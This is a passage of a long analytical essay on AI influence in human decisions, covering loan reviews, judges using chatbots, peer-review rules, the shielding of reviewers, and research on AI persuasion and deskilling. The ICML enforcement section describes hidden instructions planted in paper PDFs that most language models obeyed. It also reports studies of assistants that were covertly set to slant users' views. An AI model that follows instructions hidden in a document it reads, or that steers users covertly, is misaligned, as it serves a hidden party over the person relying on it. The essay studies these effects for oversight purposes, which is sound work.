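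So even the court rule falls well short of covering every use of AI. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that explains the law, or to a dispute over a garden fence unless the judge has to assess somebody's behaviour. It also leaves room for dispute about how far AI influenced a decision. A judge who has read a personality profile can say that they didn't base the decision on it at all, and a court of appeal would have to decide whether to believe them.

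The law's third article has received less attention but may be more useful for joint decisions. It gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results are cited against them. It doesn't contain the words "basis" or "sole", so if the translator's bank cited the score as a reason for refusing the loan, the translator could have relied on this article even if the officer had read the file carefully.

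### Judges who consulted a chatbot

Judges now consult AI in ways the legislators of 1978 could hardly have foreseen. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for treating a child with autism. The judge ruled for the child and included in the judgment several questions put to ChatGPT, along with its answers. One question was whether children with autism are exempt from such fees. This case is very close to version 2, because the judge asked about a rule and not about the child.

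Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024 and found no breach of due process, mainly because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT, so the program had not replaced the judge. It also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines. Since consulting ChatGPT did not by itself invalidate the judgment, the court in effect rejected the idea that any use of AI should trigger the right.

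The court's reason depends on the order of events, and the order of paragraphs in a judgment is weak evidence of the order in which a judge thought of them. But the Cartagena judge printed the whole exchange with ChatGPT, which made it unusually easy for anyone to compare its answers with Colombian law and see whether the decision was justified without them.

*VP Evans v HMRC* (2025) is closer to version 3. A judge in the tax chamber of the UK's First-tier Tribunal disclosed using AI to summarise documents, but said the summaries were only a first draft, which the judge had checked for accuracy. The judge had not used AI for legal research. The dispute was about which documents the tax office had to hand over, and the tribunal decided it on paper, without witnesses whose honesty it had to assess. A checked summary in such a case is about as harmless as AI assistance to a judge can be, yet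 a right triggered by any use would cover it just as it would cover a machine-written judgment.

In both cases the judge volunteered the information. When nobody does, a party may have to infer the use of AI from indirect evidence, as the losing party tried to do in *LaPaglia v. Valve*. John LaPaglia, a customer of the video game company Valve, lost an arbitration against it and in April 2025 asked a federal court in California to annul the award, alleging that the arbitrator had left the decision to AI. His petition said that the arbitrator had told the parties about using ChatGPT to write a short article, and that the award mentioned facts that were not in the record. It also cited ChatGPT output describing a passage in the award as apparently machine-written.

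None of this proves much, because people also get facts wrong, someone who uses a chatbot for an article may not use it for an award, and ChatGPT can't reliably recognise machine-written text. If any use of AI triggered the right, a losing party would only need to show that AI was used, not that it affected the decision, and would have a strong reason to look for odd phrases.

### Rules for judges

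Guidance for judges mostly permits AI but restricts how they may use it. The charter for French administrative courts bars judges and staff from using AI to interpret a legal rule, establish or assess facts, apply a rule to a case, conduct legal reasoning or propose an outcome. But the courts chose not to block online chatbots on work computers. Judges may use one to find case law on a topic if they then check that the decisions exist, that the chatbot summarized the holdings correctly, and that it didn't miss the most important decision.

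Finding the law will often be hard to separate from interpreting it. A chatbot that lists five rulings on irregular income will usually explain what each one means, and the order of the list already implies which ones matter. The Conseil d'État seems aware of this. It warns that a ready-made first answer is hard to abandon and recommends thinking about the question before consulting AI.

Confidentiality is the stricter limit in practice. Nobody may upload pleadings, documents from a case file, a reporting judge's notes or a draft judgment to an outside system. This rule prevents most case-specific outputs, but it is unrelated to who makes the decision. The obstacle would disappear if the courts ran their own secure system.

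Cour de cassation (2025), a report by a working group at France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, proposes such systems. The group asked all the court's judges what they wanted from AI and found no need for help with deciding. It recommends human involvement at every stage, from analysing the file to drafting the decision, with AI helping occasionally at the judge's request. Yet its list of possible uses includes mapping the key elements of a dispute, estimating how complex a case is, and helping to draft judgments. The group admits that drafting tools may affect the decision. A map of a dispute could too, as the summary in version 3 does when it leaves out the translator's contract.

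Guidance for judges in England and Wales is more permissive about summaries. The April 2025 version lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, provided the judge checks the result, but recommends against using chatbots for legal analysis. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe also assume that courts will use AI, and call for courts to adapt the tools to judicial work and keep them under public control.

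### Peer review without language models

The most informative test of a complete ban comes from academic peer review rather than law. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) relies on volunteer researchers to review submitted papers. Its decisions matter to authors' careers, though less than a court's or a bank's decisions matter to the people they affect. For 2026 the organisers created two sets of rules. Policy A prohibited large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, at every stage of reviewing. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the text of a review, but not to judge the paper.

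Authors could require Policy A for their own papers, much as an applicant might opt out of AI. Any author who did had to be willing to follow Policy A when reviewing. The organisers assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they received.

In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain why they did not ban LLMs for everyone. They surveyed 500 past reviewers, and 74 answered. As reviewers, about 40 per cent strongly preferred the ban and about 30 per cent the permissive rules. As authors, about half would require the ban. In the answers on writing, around 40 per cent indicated that losing LLM help would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. With so few replies these figures are rough, but they suggest that a uniform rule either way would have alienated many of the people the conference depends on.

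Even ICML's ban exempted "inadvertent use" in tools that are not traditionally based on LLMs, such as web search and spelling checkers. This was sensible, since search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results. But a reviewer may read such an answer inadvertently the first time and much less so after many searches. Applying the exemption therefore requires judging the reviewer's state of mind, which a ban is supposed to avoid.

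Institutions also disagree about which uses are harmless, as a comparison of their rules with the two mildest joint decisions in the loan example shows:

| Rules | Asking what a rule or concept means, as in version 2 | Getting a summary of the material, as in version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, Policy A | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| ICML, Policy B | Allowed | Forbidden |
| French administrative courts | Forbidden if the AI interprets the law, but it may search for case law | Outside systems may not receive case files |
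| Judges in England and Wales | Discouraged for legal analysis | Potentially useful, if checked |

ICML's organisers forbade AI summaries because they wanted people to assess the papers, and a reviewer who reads a summary instead of the paper has handed over part of the assessment. Legal guidance focuses more on the risk that a chatbot may invent law. Because both concerns are reasonable, it is hard to name a kind of AI consultation that everyone would agree to exempt, which gives some support for letting any consultation trigger the right.

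### How ICML caught its reviewers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, to include both phrases in the review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to an LLM and copied its answer, the phrases would usually appear. The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a reviewer would hardly ever write both by accident. A person then checked each flagged review.

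The organisers found violations in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed to work without LLMs. They had not assigned the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive rules. They deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool who had used LLMs for more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because the authors who had to review in return for submitting those papers had broken the rule. They estimated the probability that they had wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001.

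The 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs, so the detected rate of cheating under the ban was higher. If half the reviews had been written under the ban, for example, it would have been about 2 per cent. The true rate must be higher still, but these figures are not enough to calculate it. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time, but this applies only to reviewers who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer unchanged. Reviewers who rewrote the answer, or asked questions without uploading the paper, would probably have escaped detection. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period.

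The organisers made no judgment about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who had read the paper closely and used an LLM to improve the wording faced the same penalty as one who had not opened the paper. A trigger based on any use must work this way, because considering how much the LLM contributed would bring back a threshold of influence.

The method would help little at the translator's bank. ICML controlled the PDF and got back a page of text in which a planted phrase could appear. In version 3, the summary stays on the officer's screen and the only output is a refusal. In version 2, the officer never gives the chatbot a document. The bank could examine the logs of its own systems, but not those of a chatbot on an officer's phone.

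### What a strict rule gains

The main advantage of this trigger is that nobody has to work out what the officer would have decided without the score. The bank's lending system can simply record whether the officer opened it. The trigger would also cover versions 2 and 3, in which AI can determine the outcome without recommending anything. A full-automation trigger covers neither version, and a threshold has trouble covering them.

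A strict rule is also sometimes easier to enforce than a partial permission. Agarwal and colleagues note that if reviewers may polish their text with an LLM, some tools for detecting machine-written text become useless as evidence, because permitted and forbidden uses leave the same traces. Similarly, if the translator's officer may use AI to draft the letter but not to choose the outcome, nobody can tell from a machine-written letter whether the officer broke the rule.

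Another reason is confidence in the decision maker. A defendant cannot see what a judge does in chambers, and may not believe the judge's assurance that AI only helped. A rule against consulting AI at all gives the defendant something simpler to rely on. This reason is much stronger for courts than for banks, because people have to accept a judgment from a court they did not choose, and whether others accept it depends on their trust in the court. It may explain why French law has been stricter with courts since 1978. But if many people suspect judges of breaking the ban, it could damage confidence more than open and limited use would.

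There is some evidence that assisted decisions differ from unassisted ones even when nobody notices the difference in individual cases. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. LLM-assisted reviews seemed to favour LLM-assisted papers, but after accounting for paper quality, the researchers found that assisted reviews were more lenient towards weaker papers in general. The apparent favouritism arose because LLM-assisted papers were over-represented among the weaker submissions. LLMs may have made reviewers kinder, or reviewers who were already lenient or in a hurry may have used LLMs more. ICML reserved the right to assign some reviewers to its two policies at random, which could help separate these explanations.

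### What it costs

If any use of AI triggered the right, it would cover nearly every decision made in an office. Since 2020 the Cour de cassation has used an AI tool to help direct appeals to its civil chambers. If that counts as use, AI has played a part in those cases before any judge opens the file. The translator's bank probably has AI in its spam filter, its fraud checks and the search function of its document archive. A trigger that is nearly always met would do little to distinguish between decisions, and the law might as well give everyone a right to a second human decision.

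One could limit the trigger to AI used in judging the case. Deputat (2025), in *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, sets out levels of human involvement in court decisions, and the level with no AI in judging still allows AI for administrative tasks. This limit would exclude a spam filter. It is less clear whether it would exclude a program that estimates how complex a case is, because a court may then give the "simple" cases less time.

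Cost is a weaker objection than it seems, at least if the right is to a review on request. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year and 5 per cent of them ask for a review, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal. At twenty minutes a file, 500 reviews take about 167 hours. A ban on consulting AI would be far more expensive, because officers would have to assess every application without it.

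A ban would also prevent useful checks. An officer who has decided to refuse might ask a program whether anything in the file supports approval, and the program might find the translator's two-year contract. Under this trigger, asking that question would turn a purely human decision into one the applicant can challenge, so a cautious bank would tell its officers not to ask it. The Cour de cassation group gives the example, from its own work, of finding conflicting rulings in a very large body of case law, which it thinks people cannot reasonably do without AI. Litigants with similar cases have an interest in judges knowing about such conflicts.

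If consulting AI has unwelcome consequences and is hard to detect, some people will stop doing it, but others will also start hiding it. In the ICML survey, the answers on compliance suggested that breaches by reviewers forced to work without LLMs would be neither negligible nor rampant. The real rate may be higher, since people seldom exaggerate their own dishonesty. An officer who hides the use of a chatbot will probably use a private account, outside the bank's security and record-keeping. The translator's financial data might then end up with an outside company, and the evidence needed for a later complaint would be gone.

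### A summary and a question about a rule

Version 3 is the better argument for the trigger. The officer refuses the translator a loan because the AI summary omits the new contract. A right to review would give the translator a second officer, who would find the contract if required to read the original file. The translator would not have to prove that the summary caused the refusal, or even know that it left anything out.

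In version 2, the same right would oddly let the translator demand a review because a chatbot misstated the rule on short contracts, but not if a colleague did. A chatbot may repeat its mistake to every officer who asks, while a colleague misleads only a few. This difference is a good reason for the bank to check the chatbot, but individual reviews help only the applicants who ask for them. The reviewer might also consult the same chatbot and so confirm the error.

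Under a narrower trigger, the right would apply only if the AI produced an output about the specific case. It would then cover versions 3, 4 and 5 but not version 2. It would also leave out spam filters, dictionaries and most searches.

### Would disclosure be enough?

Any use of AI can also trigger a duty to disclose, which is a lighter consequence. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, adopted this rule for 2026. Its authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of an LLM and remained responsible for what it produced. ICLR penalized concealment and false statements, not use itself, so honest users had no reason to hide their use. Enforcement still involved a threshold, because ICLR announced that it would reject papers with "extensive" undisclosed use.

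French administrative law similarly requires an office to tell people when it bases a decision about them on an algorithm. An amendment from the 2018 reform, reproduced in Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022), would have made decisions without this notice void. A bank or office that faced such a penalty would be unlikely to forget the notice. But the penalty has no effect when nobody discovers the use, so a disclosure duty depends on detection as much as a ban does. Its advantage over a ban is that decision-makers have less reason to hide their use of AI.

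The content of the disclosure matters more than its existence. A line at the bottom of every letter saying that the bank may use AI would satisfy a loosely written law, but the translator would learn nothing from it about the decision. If the bank instead enclosed the summary the officer read, the translator would notice the missing contract within a minute, without an expert or an inspector. In version 2, the officer could quote the chatbot's answer about short contracts, as the Cartagena judge quoted ChatGPT's, and the translator could ask to see the actual rule.

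Enclosing a summary takes the bank almost no effort, since the text already exists. A score is harder to share, because 11 per cent means little without an explanation, and the bank may want to keep its model secret. Some summaries will also contain information about other people, which the bank would have to remove.

Disclosure alone does not oblige anyone to act on what the translator finds. The translator could write back about the contract and receive the same refusal. The duty to disclose would have to come with a right to an answer from someone at the bank who can change the decision. The review would be quicker because that person would start from a specific objection rather than the whole file. A nominal review would also be easier to recognise, because the answer would not deal with the contract.

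## Can a decision maker be shielded from AI influence?

If the translator asks for a human review and the reviewer opens a file with "11 per cent" at the top, the score may influence the second decision as much as the first. The bank can prevent this by withholding the case-specific output, such as the score or an AI summary. It has much less control over background AI influence, which it cannot undo before the review. The reviewer may have worked with the software for years, learned the lending rules from a chatbot, and formed opinions about self-employed people while writing with an AI assistant.

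### Deciding before seeing the score

The simplest protection is to change the order of work. The officer reads the translator's papers, records a decision with a short reason, and only then opens the score. The lending system locks this first decision. If it is final, the score cannot affect the case, but the bank also gets no benefit from the score. If the officer may enter a revised decision, the score can still change the outcome, but the record will show when it did.

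People sometimes change their answer after seeing an AI's, even if they recorded their own first. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces at a time and recorded whether the faces were more sad or more happy overall. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They did so in 33 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed. An officer who has spent twenty minutes on a file may hold to a judgment more firmly than someone who has glanced at some faces.

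The experiment also points to a slower effect. Over 300 rounds, working with the biased AI made participants' own judgments more biased. An officer who sees a score after every file learns a little each time about how the software tends to score. Recording a judgment before opening the 300th score protects the officer from that score, but not from the influence of the previous 299.

The timing of advice may matter more than people's respect for machines. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a research review for the French data protection authority, describes a study in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a person, though people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the supposed AI advice lower, but the quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whatever the label. Barot suggests that the doctors may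 have followed the advice simply because they had no chance to form a view beforehand. If so, forming a view first should also help against bad advice from a colleague.

Judging first has a drawback. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that people who have committed to a prediction then interpret the AI's output from that starting point. Barot warns that they may find it hard to change their minds, and thinks the method is most useful for people who are still unsure. An officer who dislikes freelancers and has already entered "refuse" may dismiss a favourable score as a mistake, so judging first protects the translator less from a biased officer than from a bad score.

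### Releasing the file in stages

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of this method, called sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the trace from the crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner then compares the two. Other information about the case, such as a confession, comes last or not at all. Any later change to the notes on the trace stays on record.

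Brandon Mayfield's case shows why the order matters. The FBI arrested Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, after the Madrid train bombings of 2004 because his fingerprint seemed to match one on a bag of detonators. A computer search of the FBI's database had returned his print as one of the closest matches. The Spanish police then matched the print on the bag to another man. The US Justice Department's Inspector General found that the FBI's examiners had partly reasoned backwards, finding features in the blurred print after seeing them in Mayfield's. The computer search made this mistake easier, because a search through millions of people's prints can easily turn up an innocent person whose print looks very similar.

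A bank could release the translator's file in four steps:

1. The officer receives the application, accounts and contracts without any AI output, estimates the translator's income and lists any doubts.
2. The officer puts those doubts to the translator and adds the answers to the file.
3. The officer decides and records a reason.
4. The officer sees the score and may change the decision, but has to explain why.

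Unlike a single first answer, this method commits the officer to findings of fact as well as to a verdict. If the officer records an income of €3,000 a month in the first step and €2,400 after seeing the score, an inspector can ask what in the accounts justified the change. The method guarantees only that the score did not affect the early notes, which may still be careless.

Shielding a decision maker also requires the original papers. In version 3 of the loan example, the officer reads an AI summary. The bank would have to withhold that summary and, if it had stopped giving its officers the full file, resume doing so.

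### A fresh review

A fresh review goes further by bringing in a person who has not seen the AI output. A clerk removes the score, the recommendation and any AI summary from the file, along with the first officer's decision and notes. A second officer receives the original papers and whatever the translator has added, then decides and writes down the reasons. For the right to have any effect, the second decision has to replace the first when the two differ.

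Removing the first officer's decision is as important as removing the score. The doctors in Barot's example also followed bad advice when they thought it came from a person. If the first officer followed the software, that officer's decision to refuse just repeats the software's recommendation.

Barot also describes an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide the same case independently, and a panel or another expert settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI. At the bank, the third person might receive two unsigned recommendations with reasons. Disguising their source would take some work, since a loan officer would be unlikely to write an estimate like "11 per cent". The software could still catch mistakes, but nobody would review a wrong refusal if the officer and the software agreed on it.

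Barot describes a study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine learning system and sometimes without. Overall they did about equally well either way, and worse than the system alone. But when the system was wrong, clinicians who had seen its recommendation did worse than those who had not. A reviewer who has not seen the system's output should therefore be most useful to people whom the software has wrongly refused, but in other cases the reviewer goes without advice that was probably right.

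### What gets through

Removing an AI's score from a file may not hide it from the decision maker. The score may still be reflected in a red mark, a place in the queue, a proposed interest rate or a colleague's note that the applicant "looks risky". If the bank hides the score only when someone asks for a review, the reviewer can also tell from the empty field that the first answer was no.

The reviewer would usually know that the application had been refused anyway, because people rarely ask for a review of an approval. If 90 of every 100 reviewed refusals are correct, a reviewer who knows this may expect to refuse before reading the file. The bank could hide the first result by mixing 20 approved applications in with every 20 real reviews. At 20 minutes a file, this would add less than seven hours of work.

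This works only if nothing else in the file reveals the refusal, and a letter from the translator complaining about it would. So shielding the reviewer conflicts with letting the translator be heard. A clerk could turn the complaint into a neutral addition to the application, such as "the applicant has supplied a new two-year contract", but the reviewer would then hear the translator only through the clerk.

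AI influence is harder to remove when software selects which cases people examine. Suppose the bank has 1,000 employed and 1,000 self-employed applicants, and fraud software picks 50 of the employed and 200 of the self-employed for close reading. The readers know nothing about the software and find a disqualifying irregularity in 10 per cent of the files in each group, so they refuse 5 employed and 20 self-employed applicants. If irregularities are equally common in the files nobody read closely, the self-employed receive four times as many refusals even though the readers treated every file fairly. Blinding the readers does not correct this, because the software affects the outcome by selecting whose files they read.

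An AI summary has a similar effect within a single file. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, found that they accepted only ideas they agreed with, but could choose only among the ideas the assistant presented. An officer may likewise judge every fact in a summary sensibly and never learn about the contract it omits.

Finally, the translator may have used a chatbot to write the covering letter. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how such help changes the way readers see the writer as well as the text. A reviewer might find the translator more businesslike than they are, or less sincere. The bank could remove this influence only by throwing out or rewriting the applicant's own words, which would defeat the purpose of a procedure meant to let the applicant be heard. It makes more sense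 to shield the reviewer only from AI output that the bank introduced.

### Assistants that change their users' minds

Even if the reviewer's file contains no AI output, AI may have shaped some of the reviewer's opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to argue either for or against social media.

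Afterwards, 45 per cent of participants with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant, so they had not simply clicked through the suggestions. Few noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 30 per cent of those whose own view the assistant contradicted and to only 10 per cent of those whose view it supported.

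Later experiments with more than 2,500 people found the same effect on weightier subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes didn't protect them. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, now writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. This is the same precaution as recording a judgment before seeing the score, but it helps only if people know in advance which of their opinions the AI might influence.

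These assistants were designed to be extreme. In a sample of the complete sentences that Jakesch and colleagues' assistant suggested, raters found that 86 per cent supported the side it was set to support. The researchers measured opinions shortly after the task, so the experiment can't show how long the change lasted. Ordinary chatbots may have much less effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for one side clearly changed people's political views, while models without such instructions had no measurable effect.

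This is reassuring about an officer who uses a general chatbot to tidy up emails, but less so about specialised tools, which a company can steer without thinking of it as persuasion. If a bank sets its drafting assistant to write firm, confident refusal letters, its officers spend their days co-writing one-sided arguments for refusing people.

### Hidden hints and open argument

The best evidence on slow, hidden influence is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments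 shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation by 21.

Part of the reason may be that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the hidden arguments rarely came up. The experiment is therefore better evidence about background influence from general use than about a tool like a loan officer's software, which comments on the same kind of decision hundreds of times a month. But it is strong evidence against the idea that anyone who chats with AI gradually loses their independence.

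However, AI can be more persuasive than expert humans when it argues openly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on British policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

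The models' advantage seems to have come from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited one model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In version 2, the officer who asks a chatbot about irregular income may get ten correct statements and one wrong one, and find the whole answer more convincing because it is long.

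Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. So a conversation the officer had on the morning of the decision could matter to the translator, but one from last spring is unlikely to matter much. If officers consult a chatbot every week, the effect may not have time to fade.

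Some training might help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more encouraging result than the failed disclaimer, but a bank would want to know whether the protection extends from politics to lending rules.

### Can the reviewer still decide alone?

A fresh review is of little use if the reviewer has forgotten how to judge a file without the software. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

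*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This resembles Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, the difference that remains once people lose a tool. But nobody assigned the examinations at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres.

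Critics also disputed what the fall meant. In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may practise detection less because they give more attention to other parts of the work, and that this shift need not be harmful. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. They added that if doctors in the comparison groups of other trials had lost some skill, those trials would exaggerate the benefit of AI. The bank could likewise overestimate the benefit of its software if it tested the software by hiding scores from officers who had come to depend on them.

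A Norwegian trial that ran from 2021 to 2025 followed 13 doctors through more than 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
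|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error barely excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the different results don't come from opposing groups of researchers. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, is also reassuring. But the AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, and people are less likely to come to depend on a tool that makes no difference to them. Also, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

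On this evidence, a general loss of skill looks doubtful. A bank should perhaps worry more about new officers who have never decided a file without a score. They have no earlier skill to lose, so a before-and-after comparison would not reveal that they lack it. If every officer decided some files without the score each month, they would get practice and the bank would learn how much the score normally changes their decisions.

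### Books, colleagues and experts

The officer in version 1 uses no AI but is still influenced by other sources. They may have learned about irregular income from a textbook, become cautious under a strict first manager, and read a newspaper article about freelancers who went bankrupt. Nobody would deny that the officer, rather than the textbook's author, refused the loan. If a decision influenced by an opinion from a book is still a human decision, it is hard to see why one influenced by the same opinion from a chatbot would not be.

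This reply is largely right about any single decision. AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared once it had to write at their speed, which suggests that it does what a persuasive colleague does, only more of it. One difference is how people respond. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner they believed was either a person or an AI. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. People argued back less when they believed they were talking to an AI, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and so it persuaded them more. An officer who would dispute a colleague's reading of a rule might therefore not challenge a chatbot's.

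Larger differences appear across many decisions. Suppose officers at each of five banks have a 20 per cent chance of misunderstanding the translator's kind of income. If they make mistakes independently, the chance that all five banks refuse the translator for this reason is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on the same assistant and share its mistakes, the chance is 1 in 5. A shared assistant could therefore hurt the translator's chances at every bank, whereas a strict manager affects only one. Popular textbooks and national credit agencies already cause some shared mistakes, so AI would extend an old problem.

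Control by a few companies is also a matter of degree. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that firms supplying the most persuasive models could gain power by choosing which positions those models argue for. For now, models differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on more than 19,000 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Newspaper owners have long had a comparable power over which subjects the public thinks about, a comparison *Reactive Writers* also makes. But anyone can buy a newspaper and see its slant, whereas a chatbot's answers are private and vary between users. Jakesch and colleagues note that even a model's developers may not know which opinions its answers favour.

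*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. A textbook on credit risk persuades in this sense. The slanted writing assistant fits neither description neatly if its slant is accidental, because nobody means to deceive its users, but they can't reject an influence they haven't noticed. This is the best reason to treat background AI influence differently from the influence of a book.

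But a second officer would probably share the slant, so it makes more sense to test the assistant, or to make sure banks don't all use the same one.

### The errors that shielding lets through

Withholding AI output from a decision maker also removes the help it would have given. Across 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, reviewed in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, AI reduced the share of adenomas that doctors missed by 55 per cent. A doctor who would have missed 20 adenomas out of 100 would miss 9 with AI. Most of the extra adenomas found were tiny, and doctors also removed 39 per cent more polyps of a harmless type, so the benefit to patients is smaller than the 55 per cent figure suggests. Even so, few patients would choose a doctor without AI just to have a purely human examination.

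At the bank, a shielded officer may overlook a forged payslip that the software would have flagged, or miss the translator's contract on page 31 that a decent summary would have listed. A good score might also have changed the mind of an officer prejudiced against freelancers. Shielding every decision would harm some of the applicants it was meant to protect.

These drawbacks are easier to accept at the review stage. Someone who has already been refused loses little if a new reviewer wrongly refuses them again, as long as the review cannot leave them worse off. The bank bears the risk that the reviewer approves someone who won't repay. It can reduce that risk by letting the reviewer decide first, then passing on facts from the software that a person can check, but not the score. For example, the reviewer could make a phone call to check whether the employer on a payslip closed in 2024, whereas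 a score of 11 per cent would only give them a reason to defer to the software.

Some systems are designed not to give a verdict. Holmberg and colleagues describe one that asks the decision maker questions to prompt reflection, and another that presents evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending any. The second system might show an officer that the translator's income dropped in March and that a new contract started in April. The software still selects which evidence to show, so the officer would need the original file to find out what it had left out.

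## Could the law do without a single line?

A fresh review is the strongest remedy the translator could get, but also the most expensive. A law with a single line grants a remedy to everyone on one side and nothing to anyone on the other. A legislature could avoid this in two ways. It could impose duties that get heavier as the AI contributes more to the decision. Or it could stop asking who made the decision, and regulate how good decisions are and how people can challenge them.

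A graded law might have four steps. A bank, for example, would have to tell applicants whenever AI contributed materially to their case. It would have to explain any refusal that rested on an AI output, and have a person review that refusal if the applicant asked. For a few kinds of decision, it could not let a machine decide at all. Parts of this scheme already exist in different fields.

### Notice

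The later steps depend on notice, because people don't ask for an explanation of software they don't know was used. A bank that believes its officers' involvement is meaningful may conclude that it needn't tell applicants about automated decisions. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that if an organisation is wrong about this, the mistake is practically impossible to detect. Levitina proposes that organisations always tell people about the automation, how much the human contributes, and how the two interact. The person and the program would count as parts of one decision process, so the bank would have to give notice without first settling which of them decided.

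The EU's AI Act includes a narrower duty. An organisation must tell people when it uses a "high-risk" AI system to make or assist decisions about them. High-risk uses include recruitment, exam grading, welfare benefits and credit scoring, but not a chatbot that explains a bank's rule on irregular income.

### An explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the same act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation makes a significant decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, and a person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

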